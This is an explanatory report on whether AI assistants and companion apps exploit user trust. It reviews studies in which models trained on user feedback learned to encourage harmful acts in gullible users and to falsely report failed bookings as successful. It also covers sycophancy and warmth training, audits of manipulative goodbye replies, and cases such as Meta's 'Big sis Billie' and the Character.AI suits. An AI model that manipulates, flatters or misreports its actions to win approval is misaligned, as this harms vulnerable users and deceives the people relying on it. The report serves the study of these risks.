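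Research on well-known persuasion techniques gives this some support. Salespeople often start with a small request to prepare the customer for a larger one, but in reviews of experiments, this technique explains only 2–3% of the variation in whether people comply. Gordon's 1996 review of 69 studies found that ingratiation, which includes flattery, makes people like the flatterer more but does not reliably get the flatterer what he wants.

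Persuasion also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people whose opinions an AI had shifted in their experiments. The effect fell from 12.9 points out of 100 right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of an AI's effect on political opinions remained after one month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is more alarming, but it is based on about 53 people.

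The trials partly support the sceptics. Jones and colleagues' students were harder to mislead about things they were sure of. When feedback had also shown that the adviser was bad, only 21% of students who were sure of their answer gave in to it, though most of those who were unsure still did. Kirk and colleagues' participants grew tired of charm and disliked too much of it. The quiz probably also exaggerates how easily people give in, because the students weren't paid for correct answers and would surely think harder about a loan.

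People often failed to guard against bad advice when they had no way to check it. Unsure students who got no feedback followed an adviser 89% of the time, even after it had been wrong four times in a row. A warning is a poor substitute for checking, since more than half of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers chose a sponsored book after hearing that the chatbot would promote it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving the experts' position to rejecting it after talking to an AI, whether or not the AI was warm or tailored its answers to them. Participants who knew more about AI were more likely to switch.

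Noticing mistakes also doesn't always make people trust an AI less. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time even though they recognised its imperfections. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) observed people using chatbots in daily life and found that they kept coming back despite errors because they felt more capable with the chatbot than without it. This can be sensible, since an assistant that is wrong one time in ten may still save its user hours a week. But it means Robin could make a few bad recommendations, deliberate or not, without losing her as a user.

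In some experiments, trust did change with use. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), repeated misleading explanations from an AI slowly lowered people's trust in it, and runs of correct ones raised it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students learning to use a coding assistant. About half trusted it more after a lecture. Of those, 49% trusted it still more after using it on a project, and 40% trusted it less. So many of them may have changed their minds because a program that fails to run is fast and unmistakable feedback.

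Persuasion fades, but this is also less reassuring when the aim is a transaction. A campaign that wins someone's support in May needs it to last until the election, but Robin needs the woman to agree for only one evening, because the loan will still bind her after she has forgotten why it sounded like a good idea.

Small average effects can also matter if enough people are exposed. If one additional person in 23 developed the trial's pattern of wanting more and liking less, that would be about 43,000 people among a million users. This pattern is not a diagnosis, and most of those people might never be harmed. But an operator that wanted to exploit attachment would need only the users who had become attached.

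### From weeks to years

Conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted a little over a minute on average, and each participant had all five in one sitting. Someone who consults an assistant every day for three years will have more than a thousand conversations with it, about matters that affect her life. The quiz can show how people respond to a short run of right or wrong answers, but not what it is like to doubt an assistant after years of relying on it for help with such matters.

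The trends in the month-long trial cannot simply continue. The average participant's sadness at parting rose by about two points a week, to around 49 out of 100 at the end. If these trends continued, the average user would reach the top of the scale in about six months, and the warm versions' lead in engagement would disappear in less than three weeks. Attachment might level off, collapse once the novelty had gone, or keep growing in a few people and fade in the rest.

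Kirk and colleagues also paid people to come back every weekday. Outside a trial, people who find an assistant tiresome stop using it, so after three years the remaining users are the ones it suits. An average over a cross-section of the public may describe them poorly. Surveys of long-term users, on the other hand, miss everyone who left.

Some changes may be too slow for a month-long trial to detect. A user might gradually stop asking her sister about money, or forget how to compare two loans. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that measures of trust and reliance may not reveal whether people's own judgment is getting worse. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three rounds of questions and found that they rated AI as more reliable as they gained experience. Such ratings can't show whether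 the AI deserved them or people had become worse at judging it.

Years of use could also make people harder to fool, since some signs of bad advice appear late. The woman may learn that her loan was expensive when she refinances or hears what a colleague pays. But Jones and colleagues note that outcomes like these have many causes, so people may struggle to trace them to the advice. Two years later, she might blame interest rates, the lender or her own haste, and still ask Robin to help her find a better deal.

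## Tests of how training can teach models to exploit users

Users who can't tell that an assistant's bad advice caused their loss may still reward the assistant. Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train models on those ratings. A model trained this way may learn to exploit some users even though nobody at the company wants it to.

### How a reward can favour exploitation

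In this kind of training, the developer collects conversations, scores each one and adjusts the model to make answers like those in the high-scoring conversations more likely, then repeats the process with the adjusted model. The score may be based on the user's approval, whether she returns the next day or how long she stays. Harm to her affects the score only if it changes whichever of these the developer measures.

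Suppose 1,000 people ask Robin whether to buy something they can't afford, and the operator trains Robin on their approval. Among the 980 who are fairly level-headed, 70% give a thumbs-up to honest advice against the purchase and 30% to encouragement to buy. Among the other 20, who are lonely and easily hurt, 40% give a thumbs-up to honest advice and 90% to encouragement.

| Robin's behaviour | Thumbs-ups from the 980 | Thumbs-ups from the 20 | Total |
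|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 686 | 8 | 694 |
| Encourages everyone | 294 | 18 | 312 |
| Honest with the 980, encourages the 20 | 686 | 18 | 704 |

Robin scores highest by singling out the 20. The other 980 get the same honest advice as before, so they see nothing wrong. Approval rises from 69.4% to 70.4%. If the operator tested each version on about 33,000 people, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and it might well release the exploitative version because of it.

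Training can pick up a gain of only one point because it adjusts the model conversation by conversation, and in conversations with the 20, encouragement beats honesty by 50 points. The model must be able to recognise them, though. Robin gains half a thumbs-up on average for each of the 20 it identifies and loses 0.4 for each of the 980 it wrongly encourages, so wrongly encouraging 25 of the 980 cancels the gain from identifying all 20. A persona that remembers months of someone's troubles should make fewer such mistakes than one that has just met her.

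If a model were scored on how much time users spent with it, it might learn other habits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and people who would have talked for hours anyway may be more likely to bring up romance. But training a model to imitate its longest conversations would teach it to send such messages whether or not the messages had made those conversations longer.

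Researchers are still developing ways to train models on engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that developers could use simulated rewards to encourage addictive behaviour, and says its own aim is long-term satisfaction.

### A model that singled out gullible users

The best-known demonstration of such targeting is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated its answers.

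At the start, the model almost always behaved safely. In the first experiments, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful answers, and the model began giving them within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.

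In a fourth setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This case is closer to Robin's loan than the therapy conversations are, because the model could exploit any user who couldn't see what it had done, not only gullible ones.

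Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their drug use, so Williams and colleagues then made only a minority of the therapy users vulnerable. They had another model write backgrounds that made some users gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the rest independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the minority was even smaller. It also appeared when the backgrounds did not tell the model which users were gullible, so the model must have picked up other cues.

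The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing in standard safety training did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the therapy setting the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also missed the problem when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

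The harmful behaviours also emerged in somewhat larger models from Google, though all of these were small compared with the models behind today's assistants. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the work by training assistants on 20,000 simulated conversations. They reported that a model became significantly more dishonest when only 10% of its users were biased. This suggests that feedback from a few users can make a model less honest in general, as well as affecting how it behaves towards those users.

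Uneven results from another experiment in the same paper are a reason to replicate that finding. Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data and measured how often the models deceived on a standard test. A version of Llama deceived 26% of the time with no bad advice, 21% when bad advice made up 5% of the data, 31% at 30% and 27% at 50%, so the rate did not rise steadily. The pattern was clearer for a Qwen model, whose rate rose from 19% with no bad advice to 26% when it made up 20% of the data.

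### What simulated users leave open

Experiments on simulated users can't establish how many real people would reward harmful advice, or how easily a model could recognise those people.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they stood for. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which, and GPT-4o then played each of those people in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the versions much as the real people did. But they reproduced individual people's judgments poorly, raised different topics and were far more alike than real people are. Simulations are therefore better evidence about the average user than about an unusual minority, which is the group that the claim about targeting concerns.

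The results from real participants give some support to a milder version of the mechanism. The researchers had trained two of the four models on ratings that people gave in an earlier study. Both models became more flattering, more relationship-seeking and wordier, and participants preferred them to the generic version. Tailoring a model to each person's own ratings made it only slightly more popular than training it on everyone's ratings together. This small average gain could hide a larger gain from treating a few people differently, because 2% of 530 people is about 11, too few to change the average much.

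Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests the training may have contributed, but there are too few cases to establish that it was the cause.

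A fuller test would measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics work on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this with participants in Britain, the United States and India, who faced decisions about finance, health and public policy. The simulated therapy conversations can measure only how often a model uses the tactics.

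### Flattery that people reward

Training on approval can go wrong outside a simulation only if real people approve of answers that serve them badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that they often do.

The researchers first measured sycophancy in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned far more often than people did. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. When given posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the models sided with 51% of writers whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. The study's main figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans, appears to be an average of percentage-point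 gaps. It can't be an ordinary ratio throughout, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero: the test used only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own life with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who received endorsement were about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

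Flattery also raised participants' belief in the chatbot's ability (competence trust) and in its integrity (close to alignment trust), each by between 6% and 9%. Some described a flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest". Flattery can therefore lead a user to trust an assistant's motives when it should make her doubt them.

In another of the experiments, 801 people read advice about an imagined quarrel. An AI had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but the flattery swayed their judgment about as much either way. Disclosing that a persona is an AI may therefore do little to weaken this kind of influence.

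The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from disapproval, which could have made people more contrite and put them off the chatbot. The researchers also measured whether people intended to return after a single conversation, not whether they did. They did not train a model on participants' ratings, so their experiments show the incentive to flatter but not its effect on training. Kirk and colleagues' experiment with real users helps fill that gap.

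### When warmth costs accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) suggests that making a model friendly without making it flatter users is harder than it sounds. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers, without rewarding the models for pleasing users.

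The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a warm model responded with sympathy to a user who felt down and thought the Earth was flat, then added, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

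Warmth seems to have been the cause, because three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when the researchers trained them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The warm models kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, although the smallest lost some knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. An operator that edited Robin's instructions to make it friendlier might therefore make its advice worse without meaning to.

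This finding is compatible with the *Science* study, where a warm tone made no detectable difference to people's judgments. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone separately from whether the answer endorsed the user, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for tone and found that the answers changed too. Together, the studies suggest that a friendly tone may not mislead people by itself, but that training a model to be friendly can change what it tells them.

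Training a model to be warm may not have to make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to sacrifice accuracy for warmth from human conversation, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. If so, training on better examples might help. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) studied a related problem, in which warmth training made models easier to trick into producing harmful material. Their remedy was to train on conversations in which a disagreeable user receives a warm, calming reply. It does not follow that this would also protect accuracy.

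The *Nature* study may also overstate the problem in practice, because people may seldom mention their sadness, state a false belief and ask a factual question in the same message. But its questions had clear right answers, and it is harder to notice when a warm assistant gives poor advice about a marriage or a loan.

### Flattery, targeting and planned betrayal

There is strong evidence that models flatter users. Cheng and colleagues observed flattery in 11 widely used models, and the people in their experiments preferred it. There is less evidence that a model will learn to single out vulnerable users, because Williams and colleagues showed this only with simulated users. The warm models' extra errors with sad users are a weaker form of this targeting, because the researchers had added the sadness to the questions and nobody profited from the errors.

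None of these experiments tested whether a model would treat a user well in order to betray her later. Williams and colleagues' main results come from conversations of one or two turns. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce much more harm than the short conversations had. When they had a model write out its reasoning, it was often willing to manipulate users and nearly always justified this as good for them. But such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers, and manipulating someone now is different from waiting to do it.

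A model scored on each conversation separately isn't rewarded for preparing for a later one, but it could still learn to cheat its longest-standing users. Suppose Robin's reward for selling the bad loan is the $300 commission, minus $980 in future fees whenever a user notices and leaves. If new users notice half the time, the sale loses $190 on average, so training discourages it. If users who have been with Robin for a year notice only one time in five, the sale gains $104 on average, so training encourages it. Robin would then serve each user honestly for months before cheating her, as a patient schemer would, but without planning to.

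Researchers could test whether a model learns to build trust in order to exploit it by training two copies on simulated users over many sessions. Only one copy would have the chance to make a profitable request in the last session. If that copy became more attentive than the other in the early sessions, even where this lowered its score at the time, it would have learned to build trust for the later request. If both copies behaved alike until the last session, it would have learned only when to cheat.

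## Audits and reported cases of products in use

An outsider can send messages to a product and record the replies to test whether it tries to hold on to its users. Goodbyes are a convenient test for companion apps, because the user wants to leave and the operator may want her to stay. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues recorded how six popular apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes, then ran experiments to test whether the replies kept people talking. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes the project.

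### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

A language model stood in for a real user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They started a new conversation each time so that the app could not draw on earlier ones. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). About a fifth implied that the chatbot would suffer, and another fifth pressed the user with questions. About 16% tempted the user with a reward, such as a selfie that the chatbot claimed to have taken. In 13%, the character acted as if it could stop the user from leaving, for instance by grabbing the user's arm, and 3% ignored the goodbye. These shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

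| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The usual headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that used the tactics (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Some published accounts give 43%, which matches the share when both Flourish and Chai are left out (347 of 800), but the match may be a coincidence. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announced a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, put the share at "over one-third", which fits 37% better.

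These figures don't measure how many real conversations end in manipulation. Only 11% to 20% of real users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. If their goodbyes drew manipulative replies as often as the scripted ones did, 4% to 7% of conversations would include such a reply. But users said goodbye much more often after long conversations, over half the time on some apps, so the most engaged users would give an app the most opportunities to manipulate them.

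The count also gives mild and severe replies equal weight. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?", and few people would call that manipulation. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters that each app displayed, so the results partly reflect which characters they picked.

Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness app, used none of these tactics in 200 replies, so a companion can let people leave without them. Its true rate may not be zero, since an app that used the tactics in 1.5% of its replies would still have about a 5% chance of showing none in 200. Flourish also differs from the other apps in more than its business model, so the comparison can't prove that the pursuit of engagement caused the difference.

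### Why people stayed

In the main experiment, 1,161 Americans chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then told them their time was up and had them say goodbye in the chat. Jessie replied either politely or with one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

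| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something still to come | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restrains the user | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Suggests that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Implies that the chatbot will suffer | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

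The widely quoted finding that manipulation raised engagement up to 14 times refers to the number of messages people sent after the most effective reply, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The increase was from a very small base, since people who received a polite farewell sent about one message for every four participants. The most effective reply kept people in the app 82 seconds longer.

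Participants' questionnaire answers suggest that they stayed out of curiosity or anger. They did not enjoy the manipulative conversations more, and guilt did not explain why they stayed. Angry participants wrote more but did not stay longer, perhaps because they were telling the chatbot off. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite. For example, one participant whose chatbot had "grabbed" them offered to talk again after 8 p.m.

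The software had told participants to say goodbye, so they hadn't chosen to leave. People with their own reason to leave, such as a bus to catch, might be harder to delay. Fifteen minutes is also too short to create much guilt, but guilt might matter far more to a person who has confided in the same character for a year.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint of "one more thing" worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. The tactic therefore seems to depend more on curiosity than on trust, so its success is little evidence of whether a persistent persona has extra influence over its users.

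### What manipulation costs the firm

When the chatbot tried to restrain users or appealed to its own suffering, people became much more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and think its maker deserved a lawsuit. Hinting at "one more thing" kept people talking longest but didn't significantly increase any of these reactions.

These tactics affect profits differently. Suppose, for illustration, that an app earns one cent for each extra minute of conversation and that a subscriber's future fees are worth $180, as in the earlier example of an app that most users abandon within a year. Having a character restrain her by the arm keeps her talking for 47 more seconds, which earns the app less than a cent. If that raises the chance that she cancels by even one in 20,000, the app loses money.

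Yet several apps produced such replies. Their makers may have judged the product by session length, which would include the extra seconds but not reflect the later cancellations. Or the makers may not have chosen the replies, since a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction can write like a possessive lover without instructions to do so. The audit recorded only what the apps wrote, so it cannot show whether the makers intended it.

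The hint is more worrying because the firm has less reason to give it up. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But readers in the final experiment rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, even though it didn't make them want to leave. In the earlier formula for when betrayal is worthwhile, q was the chance that a user both notices and leaves, and these readers only noticed. Noticing may still protect people, as the HBS AI Institute reports that those who sensed an intention to manipulate were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

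People may also fail to act on the intentions they form after reading a short exchange. A user attached to a character may resent its behaviour more than a stranger would but still be less able to leave.

### Designs that exploit the wish for a relationship

This kind of pressure also occurs outside goodbyes. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes a wider group of designs that use the impulse to form and look after relationships, getting people to serve the product's interests at the expense of their own. The paper draws on interviews and diaries from people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's exploratory conversations with Character.AI personas.

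The clearest link to money appeared in users' accounts of companions that started arguments. Some chatbots accused users of not really loving them or of wanting somebody else. The argument used up the day's free messages, and the user then had to pay or watch advertisements to make peace. Other companions begged for care with lines such as "Don't abandon me", and some asked users to do chores to earn money for them. An app that sells virtual gifts could profit from such appeals.

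Chatbots also treated ordinary remarks as brave confessions, which can lead users to make real ones. In one case, a woman asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for an essay, and it added an acknowledgement to "my human romantic partner". She took this as a declaration of love and began what she regarded as a relationship with it. Some AI companions tried to separate users from other people, including one that offered to help a user plan how to get their parents out of town.

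General assistants more often kept conversations going by praising a question, answering it and offering to do something further. Hiniker and colleagues also list this pattern, along with excessive praise and replies that make users doubt their own judgment. However, an offer of more potato recipes, for example, can be useful, and the user can ignore it. The offer is deceptive if the assistant makes it to prolong the session rather than for the user's benefit, but a reader can't tell which from the text.

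The definition requires the product to benefit, which is not clear in every example. A Character.AI persona advised someone who disliked their psychiatric medication to hide the pill and pretend to have taken it. It is hard to see how Character.AI would have earned anything from that advice, even if, as Hiniker and colleagues argue, undermining people's confidence makes them dependent and a company can charge for dependence. The researchers acknowledge that such patterns could also emerge by accident from training that rewards revenue.

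These conversations cannot show how common any of this is, because the participants in romantic relationships chose which excerpts to share, and the researcher who talked to Character.AI was exploring what its personas would do.

### Subscriptions, time and advertising

How an operator makes money affects what it gains from a long conversation. If it charges a flat monthly fee, each additional reply adds slightly to its computing bill and brings in nothing, so it mainly wants the user to renew. If it limits free messages, it wants her to reach the limit while she still has something to say. If it sells advertising, it can earn more the longer she stays. De Freitas described the goodbye as a tempting moment for companies that make money from engagement.

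Advertising also brings in a third party whose interests may conflict with the user's, as the lender's did in Robin's loan. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. It also said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it. The following month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Google already showed advertisements with AI-written answers in its search engine, but said early that year that it had no plans for them in its Gemini assistant.

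These were statements of policy, which a company can change. Outsiders can easily check whether an advertisement has a label, but promotion inside an answer is much harder to spot, as the shopping experiments showed. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same questions many times before and after a company starts advertising there, and count how often the answers recommend its products. Comparing accounts with and without advertisements would be easier, but it would miss any influence on a model that both kinds of account share.

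An operator that keeps advertisements out of its chatbot's answers still has an incentive to encourage users to confide in it. In August 2025, the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) wrote to Meta with the concern that chatbots could use conversations with children to target advertising at them. An operator that sells advertisements this way could profit when a user mentions her debts, even if the chatbot gives her honest advice.

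### Two meetings that never took place

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retiree from New Jersey, began packing to visit a friend in New York who was in fact "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious chatbot persona that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger. His wife was alarmed because he had had a stroke almost ten years earlier and had recently got lost while out walking, according to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*. He fell on the way and died of his injuries three days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*.

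A Reuters investigation by Horwitz (2025), *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, made the case public. The family had shared the messages, which are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. It insisted that it was real, proposed a date and gave an address and a door code. It asked, "Should I open the door in a hug or a kiss, Bu?!" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured to Meeting*).

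Meta declined to comment on the death, according to MWN Lifestyle. It did say that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". Meta had promoted an earlier version of Billie with Jenner, a television star, in 2023. In that statement, Meta did not say whether Billie purported to be a person, which is the more important question. Horwitz reported that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to claim to be real, and that the company changed its rules on conversations with children after Reuters asked about them.

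Meta did not market Billie as human, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* mentions disclaimers. But Wongbandue believed he was going to meet a woman, so for him the persona was covert. Disclaimers may be enough for most users but not for the few whose memory or judgment is impaired.

Billie, a Meta chatbot on Messenger, had a fixed name and character, and a vulnerable man trusted it enough to set out for another city when it invited him to visit. The invitation was clearly dangerous for someone in his condition, but it is much harder to say who gained from it. Although Meta might benefit when people spend longer on Messenger, it gained nothing from his journey. His daughter Julie told Reuters that she could understand a chatbot trying to hold someone's attention, "maybe to sell them something", but that inviting him to visit was insane.

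NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes the case of Micky Small, a screenwriter in California who had come to rely on ChatGPT for her scripts and knew throughout that she was talking to a chatbot. In the spring of 2025, it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes". It named itself Solara, and soon she was talking to it for more than ten hours a day. It promised that she would meet her soulmate at a nature reserve on 27 April, just before sunset.

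Small visited beforehand and could not find the bench the chatbot had described, so the chatbot moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. She went there on the evening it had named, and nobody came. NPR saw transcripts that include the invitation. Small insists she never asked for role play and repeatedly asked whether the story was real, but this is her own account of how two months of conversation began and developed. She believes in past lives, so the chatbot may have been building on cues that she did not think of as requests.

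Her case went through much the same steps as Robin's loan, from useful service to reliance to a request. But nobody was waiting at the beach to sell her anything. If she paid a flat fee, OpenAI would also have spent more on ten hours of conversation a day than on one hour.

Small's experience also suggests that knowing a persona is software may not keep people safe. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users realise they are talking to an AI, but that this doesn't change how their brains respond. Small was right to ask whether any of it was real, but she asked the chatbot.

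### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that year, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. She said in her complaint that he had spent months talking to a persona modelled on a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Both companies settled in January 2026, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*.

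Because the case was settled, no trial tested what part the chatbot played. The companies may have expected to lose, or they may have thought they could win but wanted to avoid a costly and painful trial. The claim that the chatbot contributed to the boy's death remains an allegation. If it is true, the harm was extreme, but neither company stood to gain from the death.

Google's connection to Character.AI is also in dispute. Two former Google employees founded Character.AI, and in 2024 Google rehired them and licensed Character.AI's technology. A Google spokesman said that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

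The same month, Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, and its founders. LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company* reports that the state linked the platform to at least two deaths, those of Setzer and a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. Attorney General Russell Coleman accused the company of getting users to divulge "their most private thoughts and emotions" and then manipulating them. He also alleged that its chatbots had posed as mental health professionals.

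The company told the Kentucky Lantern that its users' safety was its highest priority and that it had stopped Americans under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters (*Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026). It said it was disappointed that the state had sued after months of discussions with the company.

Kentucky had blacked out many of its specific allegations, and on 7 October 2026 it filed a version with the text restored. According to the Reuters report, this version describes conversations that the state says took place in 2025. One chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and recommended starvation. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children, but it does not give every user's age.

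Reuters noted that it was unclear how these conversations arose, and Character.AI did not immediately respond to its request for comment. Such a message would be stronger evidence about persistent personas if a child received it from a character they had trusted for months than if an investigator had set out to see what a hostile character would write. In either case, the product would have produced messages that any safety system should block.

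According to the filing, a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had mocked them for being mentally ill and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The email does not prove that the conversation happened as described. But if the company received the email, it had a specific warning and could less easily claim to be surprised by anything similar that happened later.

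The insults don't look much like trust exploitation, since a persona that calls its user ugly damages rapport, and an operator earns nothing when a user starves. Other parts of the suit are closer to it. Kentucky alleges that the company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and, according to The State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves To Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*, collected children's data without their parents' consent. If the state proved that the company had encouraged children to confide in its characters to profit from their time or data, it would have shown a motive that isn't evident in the worst messages.

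### Exploitation and negligent design

The cases compare with Robin's loan as follows.

| Case | Persistent persona | Trust | Harmful request or advice | Who gained from it | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wongbandue and Billie | Fixed name and character, memory unclear | Enough to set out for New York | An invitation to visit | Nobody, as far as is known | Reuters reviewed the messages; Meta declined to comment on the death |
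| Small and Solara | Yes, over about two months | Enough to wait at a beach | An invitation to meet a soulmate | Nobody, as far as is known | Transcripts include the invitation; how the story began is her account |
| Setzer and Character.AI | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged encouragement of suicide | Nobody, as far as is known | Settled without a trial |
| Kentucky's examples | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged encouragement of self-harm | Nobody from the harm itself; the state alleges a gain from engagement | Allegations; circumstances unclear |

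One way to distinguish exploitation from negligent design is to ask whether the operator would have been worse off if the user had refused. When the woman signs for Robin's loan, the operator earns $300 that it would otherwise have lost. Meta, however, would have been better off if Wongbandue had stayed at home, so his death points to negligence. The company built a character that encouraged attachment and did not stop it from inviting a confused man to an address in New York.

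Negligence of this kind can still have a commercial cause. A company that profits from attachment has a reason to make its characters warm and insistent, and less reason to pay for safeguards that make them dull. It may accept more risk than its users would, even if it never wants anyone to come to harm. The test therefore shows who profited from a particular request, but not whether the company profited from the design that made the request likely.

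The manipulative goodbyes are different because an app that earns money from engagement does lose something when the user leaves, though only a minute or so of her time. None of these audits or cases documents a disclosed assistant that earned someone's trust over months and then used that trust to sell them something against their interest. Such cases may be rare, or users who are cheated this way may rarely find out.

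### Why cases can't be counted

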